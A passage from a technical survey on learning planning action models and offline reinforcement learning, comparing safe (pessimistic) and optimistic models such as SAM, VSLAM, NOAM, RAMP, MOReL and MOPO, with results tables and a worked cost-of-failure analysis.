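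MA-SAM could learn an unsafe model if its assumption that actions have independent effects is wrong. Suppose two robots have the same push action, and a box is too heavy for either to move alone. The log shows them pushing it together, and the box moves. If the effects were independent, at least one of the pushes must have moved the box, and since both are the same action, MA-SAM infers that pushing moves it. The learned model then allows one robot to push the box alone and wrongly predicts that it will move. If the log also contained a failed attempt by a single robot, no model of independent actions would fit both records, so a learner could detect that the assumption was wrong.

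Infrequent snapshots can cause a different error. Mordoch and colleagues argue that actions between two snapshots count as simultaneous even if small delays separate them. Treating them as simultaneous is safe only if each action was already possible at the first snapshot, as their formal definition requires. Suppose that between two snapshots a truck drives from A to B and a worker then loads it there. The first snapshot shows the truck at A, so the learner concludes that loading at B does not require the truck to be at B.

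*Solving Multiagent Planning Problems with Concurrent Conditional Effects* (Furelos-Blanco and Jonsson, 2019) presents a planner that accepts actions whose preconditions and effects depend on what other agents are doing. Mordoch and colleagues only outline possible ways to extend learners to such interactions. Without any assumption about interactions, a safe learner can allow only the joint actions it has seen.

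A learner can generalise if the interactions between actions are limited. If only pairs of actions can conflict, as when two trucks try to load the same package, the learner can allow three actions together once it has seen each pair together. For cooperative effects, such as moving the heavy box, a person would have to specify the largest number of agents that can produce one. The learner could then treat these effects as conditional effects of joint actions by up to that many agents.

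When the independence assumption holds, MA-SAM can allow combinations of actions that no record contains, provided that it has determined the effects of each action. SAM's limits on unfamiliar states and unrecorded actions still apply. In the 2022 experiments with the super agent, the Taxi domain needed all 16 training trajectories because some agents did not appear in smaller sets. The guarantee covers only the actions in the plan, so it does not apply if an agent does something else.

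## Optimistic models, execution monitoring and replanning

The learners described so far allow an action only where the records prove it will work. An optimistic model learned from the same records allows an action everywhere except where they prove it will fail. Some plans made with this model will fail, so it suits agents that can recover from a failure and learn from it.

### Two models from the same records

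Aineto and Scala compute both models with one algorithm, VSLAM, which learns from failed attempts as well as successes. For each action, VSLAM keeps the largest set of preconditions that fits the records, which is the set SAM learns, and also the smallest sets that fit. At the start, the only smallest set is the empty one. Each record then changes the sets:

- **Success.** Shrink the largest set as SAM does. Discard any smallest set that contains a literal that was false before the action.
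- **Failure.** At least one real precondition must have been false. Replace each smallest set that would have allowed the attempt with several larger ones, each adding one literal that was false at the time and is still in the largest set.

The parameters of Load(package, truck, place) give six literals: the truck is at the place, the package is at the place, the package is on the truck, and the negation of each. The table shows how the two models change over four records. In the first two failures, the package is neither at the place nor on the truck.

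| Record | Pessimistic model requires | Optimistic model requires | Sets of preconditions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | all six literals | nothing | 64 |
| Success with truck and package both there | truck there, package there, package not on truck | nothing | 8 |
| Failure with both elsewhere | the same | truck there or package there | 6 |
| Failure with only the truck there | the same | package there | 4 |
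| Failure with only the package there | the same | truck there and package there | 2 |

After the last record, the models differ only on whether the package must be off the truck. A package at the place is never on the truck, so no further record can settle this, and the difference has no effect in any state that can occur. VSLAM detects that it has found the real preconditions only when the largest and smallest sets coincide, so here it would never detect that learning was complete.

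Failed actions change only the optimistic model. Mordoch and colleagues' 2026 work on online learning proves that this also holds for numeric preconditions. The convex hull of the states where an action succeeded is still the best safe precondition after the learner has seen the action fail.

The number of smallest sets can grow quickly. If each of 20 failures leaves its own pair of suspects, there are 2²⁰ smallest sets, more than a million. A learner can avoid listing them by storing one clause per failure, stating that at least one of its suspects is a precondition. Together, the clauses describe the same optimistic model.

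The effects also have a lower and an upper bound, as described earlier. After the one successful loading, the package being on the truck and no longer at the place are certain effects. The truck being at the place is only a possible effect, because it was there both before and after. This makes no difference to the pessimistic model, but the optimistic model has no preconditions yet, so in that model loading a package might also bring the truck to the place. Aineto and Scala therefore give each optimistic action several possible outcomes, one for every set of effects that fits the records.

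VSLAM can also detect some bad data. If an action fails where the pessimistic model allows it, no set of preconditions fits all the records, so either the records contain an error or the real model is of a kind the learner does not consider. SAM would not detect this because it learns only from successes.

### What a plan, or its absence, proves

Aineto and Scala prove that the pessimistic model permits exactly the transitions that all consistent models share, and that the optimistic model permits exactly those that occur in at least one consistent model. The real model is itself consistent, so its transitions lie between the two:

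T(pessimistic) ⊆ T(real) ⊆ T(optimistic).

The optimistic half of the proof starts with any transition that some consistent model permits. That model's preconditions include one of the smallest precondition sets, so the optimistic model allows the action in the same state. The consistent model's effects are one of the listed outcomes, so the optimistic model permits the same next state. It permits no other transitions, because every combination of a smallest set and a listed outcome is itself a consistent model.

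A planner can use both models. Any plan it finds with the pessimistic model is sound, and if no plan exists in the optimistic model, the problem is unsolvable. If a plan exists only in the optimistic model, the records are not enough to determine whether the problem is solvable. When a planner uses SAM's model alone and finds no plan, it cannot distinguish this case from an unsolvable problem.

Suppose the goal is for the package to be on the truck and at B at the same time. If the agent has seen only successes, the optimistic model allows a plan that loads the package at A while the package is at B. The model predicts that the package will then be on the truck and still at B, since loading at A removes it only from A. Once the agent has learned from failures that a truck can load only a package at the truck's location and unload only a package that is aboard, the optimistic model contains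 no plan for this goal, which proves that the goal is impossible.

This proof of unsolvability holds only if the records are accurate, the real model is of the kind that the learner considers, and the planner searches every possibility. A planner that runs out of time has not shown that the problem is unsolvable. Until the agent has seen an action succeed, that action could have any effect on its parameters, so the optimistic model may contain plans for almost any goal.

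The planner must also treat an action's possible outcomes as choices it can make itself. Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern (2011), in *Efficient Learning of Action Models for Planning*, call this "angelic" nondeterminism. Planners for uncertain domains usually look for a plan that works whichever outcome occurs, but a problem can be solvable even when no such plan exists.

Giving each action a single outcome would make planning easier but lose the guarantee. Suppose the warning light was on before and after every recorded loading, so loading may or may not switch it on. A model that omits this effect has no plan for switching the light on, and one that includes it has no plan for delivering a package with the light off, even though either problem could be solvable in reality.

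Aineto and Scala tested both models on four standard domains, after adding extra parameters to the actions to make learning harder. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well each model separated possible transitions from impossible ones. The optimistic model generally did better at first, and the pessimistic model overtook it as the records accumulated. The pessimistic model did particularly well in Blocks, where they collected 882 failures and 66 successes. They explain that a high share of failures is associated with strict preconditions, which are closer to those in the pessimistic model. The scores do not measure how many problems a planner could solve with either model.

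The two models can also be used to check a planning model from another source. *RAMP* (Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues, 2026) notes that large language models can now build planning models from text. Such a model contradicts the records if its preconditions or effects lie outside the bounds. After the four records in the table, for example, its version of Load must require both the truck and the package to be there, and the only other precondition it may include is that the package is not on the truck. A model that passes this test is consistent with the records, but consistency is a much weaker property than safety.

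### Learning from failed plans

An agent with an optimistic model can plan as if the model were correct and let each failure correct it. Suppose the delivery agent knows how to drive. It has seen one successful loading and one successful unloading, but no failures, so its model has no preconditions for either. The truck is at A, the package is at B, and the goal is to have the package at C. If the planner always returns a shortest plan, the agent might proceed like this:

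| Plan | Why it fails | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Unload at C | truck at A, package at B | unloading needs the truck there or the package aboard |
| Drive to C, unload | package not aboard | unloading needs the package aboard |
| Load at B, unload at C | truck still at C | loading needs the truck there |
| Load at C, unload at C | package still at B | loading needs the package there |
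| Drive to B, load, unload at C | truck at B | unloading needs the truck there |
| Drive to C, unload | does not fail | |

The agent delivers the package after five failed attempts and one unnecessary drive. By then, it has learned the right preconditions for both actions.

Each failure eliminates at least one possible set of preconditions, so the failures must eventually stop. Walsh and Littman prove that the number of failures grows only polynomially with the size of the domain if no action has more than a fixed number of preconditions. Without that limit, if only one setting of 20 two-position switches opens a lock, the agent may fail more than a million times, because each failure rules out a single setting. If the agent knows that at most two switches matter, only 801 sets of preconditions are possible, so it fails at most 800 times.

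Mehta and colleagues extend this result to other kinds of action models. The agent keeps the most optimistic model that fits its experience, and every planning mistake makes it adopt a more restrictive one. The number of mistakes therefore cannot exceed the length of the longest chain of increasingly restrictive models. The agent does not need to learn the whole real model, only enough of it to reach its goals.

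This bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they occur, so an agent could make its last mistake after thousands of successes. Mehta and colleagues add that even a polynomial number of mistakes may be too many, as when an agent learns to fly a real helicopter. For applications that can tolerate mistakes only during training, they propose planned exploration, in which the agent sets its own practice problems. It tries to reach informative states, where its model predicts more than one outcome for the same action.

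*Online Learning of Action Models for PDDL Planning* (Lamanna, Saetti and colleagues, 2021) presents OLAM, an algorithm that works in a similar way. It looks for a state and an action whose result should improve the model, uses a planner to reach that state, and tries the action. After one successful Load, a good test is to try Load with the truck at the place and the package elsewhere, because the result shows whether the package has to be at the place. If both were elsewhere, a failure would not show whether the truck, the package or both had to be at the place. Jewett and colleagues also use the model's uncertainty to choose experiments, for actions with conditional effects.

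### Monitoring, replanning and dead ends

Even an agent that is not trying to learn can benefit from monitoring, which means checking during execution whether the plan can still work. One method is to work backwards from the goal and list the facts that the rest of the plan depends on at each step. When the truck reaches B in the four-step delivery, the remaining steps need the truck and the package to be at B. If they are, the agent can continue even if other facts differ from the prediction. If someone has moved the package to A, the agent makes a new plan from the state it observes.

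Replanning with the same model is enough if an outside event caused the unexpected outcome. If an error in the model caused it, the agent has to correct the model first, or the planner may return the same failing plan.

Replanning cannot help once the agent has reached a dead end, a state from which no sequence of real actions leads to the goal. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning, Action Model Learning, and Numeric Planning* (Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues, 2025) uses a Minecraft task in which the agent has to make a pogo stick and can easily reach a dead end. Three logs yield 12 planks, and the standard sequence of recipes uses 11 of them: four for sticks, five for a tree tap and two for the pogo stick. Crafting is irreversible, and the map has a fixed number of trees. If the agent can get only three logs, a single unnecessary batch of sticks uses two planks and leaves it one plank short,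 and a monitor would detect this only after the planks were gone.

Much of the theory about learning from failures assumes that the agent never gets permanently stuck in a dead end. In the mistake-bounded setting of Mehta and colleagues, each problem places the agent in a new starting state, so a ruined attempt has no lasting consequences. A mistake that destroys the agent's materials counts the same as one that changes nothing. Their planned exploration assumes that the agent can always return to any state it has left.

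An agent could use the pessimistic model to experiment without risking its goal. Before trying an uncertain action, it would list every state that might result and check that the pessimistic model has a plan to the goal from each one. To list those states, it must know what a failed attempt does. Mordoch and colleagues assume that a failed attempt changes nothing, which is reasonable in a video game but not for a robot that might drop a glass. Under that assumption, the current state is one of the possible results, so the check succeeds only when the agent already has a safe plan. The experiment then helps with later problems rather than the present one.

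### Safe plans first, optimistic plans second

NOAM (Numeric Online Action Model learner), the algorithm that Mordoch and colleagues introduced in 2026, keeps a safe model and an optimistic one for domains with quantities. It handles each new problem in up to three stages:

1. Look for a plan with the safe model, which it learns with N-SAM*, and execute any plan it finds.
2. If there is none, look for a plan with the optimistic model and execute it until it reaches the goal or an action fails.
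3. If this does not solve the problem either, explore, choosing actions whose result neither model can predict with certainty.

The optimistic learner stores true-or-false preconditions as clauses, one per failure. For numeric preconditions, it uses a support vector machine, which places a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Suppose a drive succeeded with 5 litres of fuel and failed for lack of fuel with 3. Because linear preconditions define a convex set, the drive must also fail with 1 litre. A fully optimistic model would allow the drive with any amount above 3, but the support vector machine puts the limit at 4. NOAM's second model may therefore forbid actions that are actually possible, and its recall was as low as 0.83 in one domain. If the planner finds no plan with this model, the problem may still be solvable.

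Mordoch and colleagues trained NOAM on 80 problems in each of nine domains and tested the two models separately. The table gives percentages of test problems, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Domain | Safe model: solved | Safe model: planner out of time | Optimistic model: solved | Optimistic model: impossible plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 97 | 0 | 97 | 3 |
| Depots | 71 | 27 | 94 | 1 |
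| Driverlog | 53 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Farmland | 95 | 0 | 91 | 5 |
| Pogo | 81 | 2 | 24 | 76 |
| Rovers | 50 | 4 | 88 | 0 |
| Sailing | 71 | 29 | 63 | 17 |
| Satellite | 24 | 61 | 71 | 2 |
| Sword | 96 | 0 | 93 | 7 |

(In Farmland, rounding errors made another 4% of plans miss a numeric goal. The totals suggest that this happened with both models.)

The optimistic model solved many more problems than the safe model in Depots, Driverlog, Satellite and Rovers. In the first three, the planner usually ran out of time on the problems it could not solve with the safe model, whose convex hulls have many faces, so allowing more actions was probably not the main reason for the difference there. Rovers was the only domain where the planner often reported that the safe model contained no plan, which happened for 46% of the problems.

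An optimistic model can also get effects wrong, as in the Sword domain, another Minecraft task. In training, the agent crafted sticks only when it had none, and it always had four afterwards. In both learned models, crafting therefore sets the number of sticks to four, when it should add four. The safe model allows crafting only when the agent has no sticks, so its prediction is always correct. The optimistic model lacks that precondition, so it predicts the wrong number whenever the agent already has some.

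Using both models worked best during training in most domains. In Pogo, NOAM solved 75% of the training problems, compared with 58% for a version without the safe model. But in Rovers and Satellite, the version without the safe model solved more. Mordoch and colleagues explain that safe plans contain only actions whose success is already certain, so the agent learns nothing about preconditions from executing them. An optimistic plan for the same problem might have failed but could also have improved the model.

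NOAM assumes that failed actions have very minor consequences. When it cannot solve a problem by planning, it explores until it has taken 100 successful steps or made 50,000 failed attempts.

### Safe models and reinforcement learning in Minecraft

RAMP, the strategy that Benyamin and colleagues developed in 2025, also starts with a safe model but turns to reinforcement learning when the planner finds no plan. The learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), adjusts the agent's behaviour by trial and error. Each attempt adds to the data, and successful attempts are especially useful:

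1. N-SAM updates the safe model.
2. The planner tries the same problem again with the new model.
3. If it still finds no plan, RAMP shortens the successful route by removing loops and replacing pairs of steps with single actions that the safe model allows.
4. PPO trains on the resulting plan or shortened route as an example of good behaviour.

Because the model is safe, the shortened route is certain to work, so the agent does not have to test it.

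Benyamin and colleagues compared versions of RAMP on the pogo task, using 50 problems per map size and several attempts at each problem. The table shows the share of problems each version solved at least once.

| Method | 6×6 map | 15×15 map |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| PPO with loops removed | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| The same, with shortcuts from the safe model | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Full RAMP, with planning | 1.00 | 0.84 |

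Nearly all of the improvement on the small map came from planning, while the improvement on the large map came mostly from shortcuts, which need the safe model but no planner.

They also tested the safe model without trial and error, training it on 800 expert trajectories per map size. On the largest map, a planner with this model solved 91% of the pogo problems that required at least 12 steps, while an algorithm that imitated the expert's choices solved 13%. On the easier sword task, imitation needed less data. After 40 trajectories, it solved over 80% of the problems, while the planner with the safe model did not.

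In 2026, Benyamin and colleagues tested RAMP on three standard numeric domains and a revised pogo task. On large Depot problems, PPO alone solved none. RAMP's planner found a plan in about 93% of 1,000 episodes, even though the final safe model allowed only 22% of possible action applications in a separate test. On large pogo problems, the planner ran out of time in about 282 of 300 episodes, and RAMP did no better than PPO.

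In both studies, the safe model makes the agent's plans reliable, but the agent as a whole is not safe because PPO, while in control, tries actions that may fail or use up materials. A simulator can start the next episode after such a failure or loss.

### How much a failure may cost

Whether to use an optimistic plan depends on the cost of a failure. The following figures are invented for illustration. Solving a problem is worth 100, and leaving it alone is worth nothing. The safe model solves 40% of problems. The optimistic model yields plans for 90%, and a fifth of those plans fail, so without retries it solves 72% of all problems and fails on 18%. If each failure costs c, the average value per problem is

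- safe policy: 40
- optimistic policy: 72 − 0.18c.

The optimistic policy is better as long as c is below 32/0.18, or about 178.

A combined policy tries the safe model first. Suppose a fifth of optimistic plans fail, whether or not the safe model can solve the problem. The combined policy then solves 40% of problems safely and tries optimistic plans on another 50%, so it fails on 10% of all problems. Its average value is 80 − 0.10c.

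| Cost of a failure | Safe | Optimistic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 63 | 75 |
| 200 | 40 | 36 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 40 | −108 | −20 |

In this example, the combined policy is always better than the optimistic one, and it is better than the safe policy when the penalty for a failure is less than 400. But if all the failures occur on problems that the safe model cannot solve, the combined policy is no better than the optimistic one, and both are better than the safe policy only when the penalty is less than 178.

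Allowing one retry after each failure, with the same chance of success, would raise the optimistic policy's limit from 178 to about 215. Retries would add little or nothing if failures often led to dead ends.

The NOAM results allow the same calculation with real data. In Satellite, the optimistic model solved 47 percentage points more problems than the safe one, and 2% of its plans were impossible. If a success is worth 100, the optimistic model is the better choice unless the penalty for a failure is more than about 2,350. This limit is based on only two failed plans, and one more would have reduced it by about a third. In Pogo, the optimistic model solved fewer problems than the safe one and failed on most problems, so the safe model is better whatever the penalty.

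Optimism is easiest to justify in simulators, games and other settings where failures do little harm and can be reversed. There a purely safe agent gives up problems it could solve, and it never learns from its own plans which of its preconditions are unnecessary. Over many problems, the benefit of improving the model after a failure can also outweigh the harm of that failure, but the calculation above does not include this benefit.

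The case for safe models rests partly on applications where, as Mordoch and colleagues argued in 2023, trial and error is not an option, and partly on the difficulty of predicting how often an optimistic model's plans will fail. In Pogo, the optimistic model's preconditions had a precision that rounded to 1.00 on a mixture of planned and random actions, yet 76% of the test problems ended in an impossible plan. One likely reason is that a planner searches through a very large number of possible plans, and a wrongly permitted shortcut can make an impossible plan the easiest to find. An operator would therefore have to estimate the failure rate by executing plans and counting how many fail, which a critical application cannot allow.

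## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, much as in safe action model learning, an agent must learn how to act from a fixed set of records, without trying anything out. Each record holds a state, an action, the next state and a reward, which is a number measuring how good the step was. Instead of a plan, the agent learns a policy that maximises its return, the sum of the rewards it collects. Most methods multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

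Model-based methods train a neural network, called a world model, on the records to predict the next state, and then train the policy on experience simulated by this network. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) consider offline learning suitable for healthcare and industrial automation, where an expert must approve any experiment.

### Why an optimizer finds a model's errors

A policy trained this way can earn far more reward in the world model than in reality. Researchers call this model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026) describes it as the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning.

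This happens because an optimizer selects the best predicted outcomes, and a model that is accurate almost everywhere can still wrongly predict good outcomes in a few places. Suppose a model has 200 actions, and each independently has a 1% chance of containing a false shortcut, such as a door where there is really a wall. The chance that the model contains at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A planner that seeks short plans will tend to use the shortcut whenever it leads towards the goal, while a plan chosen at random would probably miss it.

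Choosing the policy with the highest prediction does harm even when a model underrates policies as often as it overrates them. If 100 policies are equally good and the model misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen policy is overrated by about 2.5 on average, and with 10,000 policies by about 3.9. The errors also tend to be larger in the states that the search reaches. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that a planner picks actions whether or not they resemble recorded behaviour, and so takes the model into states that were rare or absent in training.

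*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured the effect on published world models. In its Wall task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones like them, and repeats. Its plans solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates was real, but by round 20 only 44% was, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors. Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. On the Wall task, predicted cost separated bad plans from good ones about as well as chance.

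Better training can shrink this problem but not remove it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two models exploitable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. It proves that any two models are exploitable if the agent can choose among all stationary policies, unless the models rank every pair alike or one of them rates all policies the same. Small disagreements may not matter, so the paper also asks when no disagreement can exceed a tolerance ε in both models. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the models' predictions, meaning that they never differ by more than δ on the probability of any event. The disagreements stay within ε if the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is at most

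H = ( 1 + ε + √( (1−ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ) / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. A model a hundred times more accurate extends H only to 101 steps.

This definition treats errors in both directions alike. A safe action model is also exploitable, since it can rank a roundabout plan above a shorter one that it needlessly forbids. That error wastes effort but does not make a plan fail. A cautious agent needs a model that does not overrate policies. MOReL and MOPO, two methods from 2020, are designed to provide one.

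### MOReL

MOReL (Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known only if the learner can guarantee that the model's prediction is within a total variation distance α of the truth. Without that guarantee, the pair counts as unknown even if the prediction is accurate.

Kidambi and colleagues then build a pessimistic version of the model:

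- After a known pair, the next state follows the learned model, and the reward is the usual one.
- After an unknown pair, the agent enters an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and which gives a reward of −κ at every step.

If κ equals R, the size of the largest possible reward, then HALT is as bad as the worst possible future. Unknown actions can therefore never make a policy look better than it is. What remains is the error on known pairs and on the starting states. For every policy π,

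V_pess(π) ≤ V_real(π) + (2R/(1−γ))·d₀ + (2γR/(1−γ)²)·α,

where V is the expected return and d₀ is the distance between the learned and the real distribution of starting states.

The last term grows quickly with the horizon. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, every return lies between −100 and 100. If α is 0.01, the bound allows the model to overestimate a policy's return by as much as 198, which makes it almost useless. To reduce that term to 1, α would have to be about 0.00005.

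Pessimism can also keep the agent from learning a good policy. If the other errors vanish, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most (2R/(1−γ))·E[γᵀ], where T is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action. At the same settings, this bound is about 73 if T is 100 and about 1.3 if T is 500. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can improve on this dependence by more than a logarithmic factor.

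Nobody can compute the distance between a network's prediction and an unknown truth, so the practical version of MOReL instead trains four networks with different random starting weights and treats a state-action pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold. In tests on four simulated robots, MOReL had the best average result in 12 of 20 settings. Without the pessimistic part, the policy's real performance could drop sharply after a few hundred training steps.

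### MOPO

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO* (Model-based Offline Policy Optimization), charge the agent for uncertainty instead of stopping it. They train the policy in the learned model with the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where u(s, a) estimates the model's error for action a in state s. The theory requires u to be at least as large as the real error everywhere. In that case, with λ = γR/(1−γ), the penalised return J̃ of any policy is a lower bound on its real return J.

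This leads to a guarantee for π̂, the policy with the highest penalised return. For any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λ·U(π),

where U(π) is the total discounted error estimate along π's path through the model. The first step uses the lower bound, and the second holds because π̂ maximises J̃. The factor of 2 in the last step arises because the penalty takes λ·U(π) off the return of π, and the model may also underrate π by as much again. The learned policy should therefore do nearly as well as the one that produced the records, since the model's errors are small where it has data.

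With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error estimate of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.99, almost the largest possible reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ and estimate u from the spread that the networks predict. They acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees".

D4RL is a collection of fixed datasets on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. For some of D4RL's simulated robots, the table compares the two methods with imitation of the recorded data and with MBPO, which MOPO extends by adding the penalty. The numbers come from the two 2020 papers.

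| Robot and data | Imitation | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay of a learner's experience | 12 | 50 | 68 | 94 |
| Hopper, half expert data | 112 | 56 | 24 | 109 |
| Halfcheetah, replay of a learner's experience | 38 | 47 | 53 | 40 |
| Halfcheetah, half expert data | 36 | 10 | 63 | 53 |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 25 | 24 | 37 | 64 |

Pessimism helped on average, but on the Hopper data with expert records, MOPO did worse than the same method without a penalty and far worse than plain imitation. MOPO did well where the task differed from the recorded one. Given records of a simulated cheetah only running, and a new reward for jumping, it reached a return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded run under the new reward.

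### What later studies found

These results do not show that the penalties worked for the stated reason. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced MOPO's learned model with the simulator's true dynamics. This removed the model errors, and with them the penalty, but the method then failed on most tasks.

This happens because such methods simulate only a few steps at a time, starting from recorded states, to keep prediction errors from building up. Some states can be reached only at the last simulated step. The agent uses its estimate of their value to update other estimates, but never acts from them and so never corrects that estimate. Any overestimate spreads, and the agent seeks out the states that caused it. The model would have had to produce false rewards of around 100 million to explain the inflated values, but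 the rewards the agent sampled stayed below 10. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had mainly been limiting this problem, so good scores are weak evidence that an uncertainty estimate detects model errors.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, dropped the penalty and simulated much longer stretches, often 64 to 512 steps, which also reduced the overestimates. Their algorithm uses uncertainty only to end a simulation early. Across 33 datasets, it was competitive with the leading pessimistic methods and set a new best result on seven.

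They illustrate the drawback of pessimism with a choice between two slot machines. The records cover only one, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays that machine, even if the other is better. Their agent tries the unfamiliar machine before settling on one. It loses a little if the new machine is worse but gains a lot if it is better. This gain depends on trying unfamiliar actions after training, which an agent that must not fail has to avoid.

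The strength of the penalty, λ, is hard to choose. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeats the MOPO approach on a simulated ANYmal-D robot. Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. A larger λ narrowed the gap between the model and the simulator but lowered the task reward in the model. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that many papers choose such settings by running policies in the target environment, often without reporting how many runs they used, so published scores are often not comparable. A hospital or factory that turned to offline learning because it could not experiment could not tune λ this way. Jackson and colleagues add that earlier model-based methods took the rule for ending an episode from the simulator, a rule that a real application might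 not supply.

Uncertainty estimates have nevertheless proved useful on real machines. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) use a cut-off much like MOReL's, ending a simulation when it leaves the region where the networks agree or when small errors have added up. With this method, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race better than a conventional controller after 11 minutes of real driving. They also describe a learned safety filter that gives no rigorous guarantee but reduced failures about a hundredfold compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures.

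In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) used exploitation to improve their world model. They trained policies that exploited the model, ran them on the real robot, and retrained the model on the resulting data. Their humanoid robot needed seven rounds, which supplied 4.4 of its 20.9 hours of data. Like other methods that learn from further action, this suits robots whose failures do little harm.

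### The two kinds of pessimism

SAM, MOReL and MOPO all make a model worse on purpose where the data are thin. The table sets them side by side.

| | SAM | MOReL | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a doubtful action | forbids it | sends the agent to HALT | charges λ·u |
| Evidence, in theory | logical proof from the records | guaranteed accuracy within α | an upper bound on the error |
| Evidence, in practice | the same proof | agreement between networks | spread predicted by the networks |
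| Guarantee | exact next states | limited overestimate of the return | real return at least the penalised one |
| What the records must cover | the actions of some solution, in varied enough states | the path of a good policy | the path of a good policy |
| Result with too little data | no plan | a policy, perhaps a poor one | a policy, perhaps a poor one |

A penalty, unlike a prohibition, still allows a risky action if the reward is high enough. If a risky shortcut adds 10 to the return and MOPO's penalty subtracts 4, the policy takes the shortcut. Yu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the agent can pass briefly through unfamiliar states and come back. MOReL's policy can also accept a small probability of ending in HALT if the rest of the return makes up for it. This trade-off may be sensible over thousands of deliveries, but it is hard to justify when treating a single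 patient.

A user also learns less from a bound on the return than from an exact prediction. With SAM, the user can check every predicted state against a limit. With MOReL, the user knows only that the average return will not fall far below the predicted one, and an acceptable average can include some disastrous runs. SAM+, which uses intervals for random outcomes, falls between the two because it proves which actions are applicable but only bounds the probability of success.

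MOReL and MOPO have data requirements similar to SAM's. They guarantee performance close to that of the policy that generated the data, much as approximate completeness does for SAM. However, SAM generalises through an action's parameters, while a neural network generalises to similar states. How far a network can do so reliably depends on how smooth the environment's dynamics are.

Both 2020 guarantees also assume that the reward function is known. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points this out, then proves a bound for a version of MOReL that also learns the reward. In classical planning, the user states the goal, so it does not have to be learned.

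### How far the analogy holds

Formally, SAM meets MOReL's definition of a detector for unknown actions. In a deterministic domain, the real model and the learned model each give a single next state, so the total variation distance between them is 0 if the states match and 1 if they differ. Guaranteeing that this distance is at most α, for any α below 1, therefore guarantees an exact prediction, which is what Juba and colleagues require of a safe action model. If the planner also knows the initial state, both error terms in MOReL's bound are zero, and no plan can turn out worse in reality than in the model.

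The practical detectors do not meet this definition, because several networks can agree and all be wrong. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) observes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make such methods perform and generalise worse. Selection makes this worse because the optimizer searches for actions where the predicted reward is too high and the estimated uncertainty is too low. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the false shortcuts in the earlier example. With 200 actions, the chance that at least one goes undetected falls from 87% to about 10%. With 10,000 actions, that chance is over 99% even with the detector, whereas a proof that excludes every false shortcut holds for any number of actions.

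In the Wall task, every network in a group can share the same error. Tian and colleagues traced the task's failures to the training data, in which the stored positions changed only half as much as the images showed. The model learned to underestimate movement by half, so planning with it produced actions that were too large. Networks retrained on the same positions would learn the same error, so their agreement is little evidence that their predictions are correct. Penalising disagreement between five networks still raised the success rate from 39% to 61%, but correcting the positions raised it to 82%. Without correcting them, Tian and colleagues reached 76% by training a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states and penalising plans whose actions differed from the inferred ones.

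Wrong positions would also cause errors in SAM, because its proof assumes accurate records. Its other assumptions, such as deterministic actions with complete parameter lists, concern the domain as a whole, so an engineer can examine them before planning starts. Checking whether several networks agree for the right reason in an unvisited state is much harder. But if one of SAM's assumptions is false, its learned model may also contain false shortcuts, and SAM has no uncertainty estimate to steer a planner away from them.

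## Benchmark comparisons of safe and unconstrained learners

Researchers compare action model learners by giving them all the same records from domains whose real models are known, much as D4RL compares offline reinforcement learning methods on shared datasets. Proofs already establish that a safe learner's plans work, so these tests measure how many solvable problems it leaves unsolved to keep that guarantee, and how often an unconstrained learner's plans fail.

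### How researchers score a learned model

The simplest scores compare the text of the two models. If pre(a) is the learned set of preconditions for action a and pre\*(a) is the real one, then

syntactic precision = |pre(a) ∩ pre\*(a)| / |pre(a)|

syntactic recall = |pre(a) ∩ pre\*(a)| / |pre\*(a)|.

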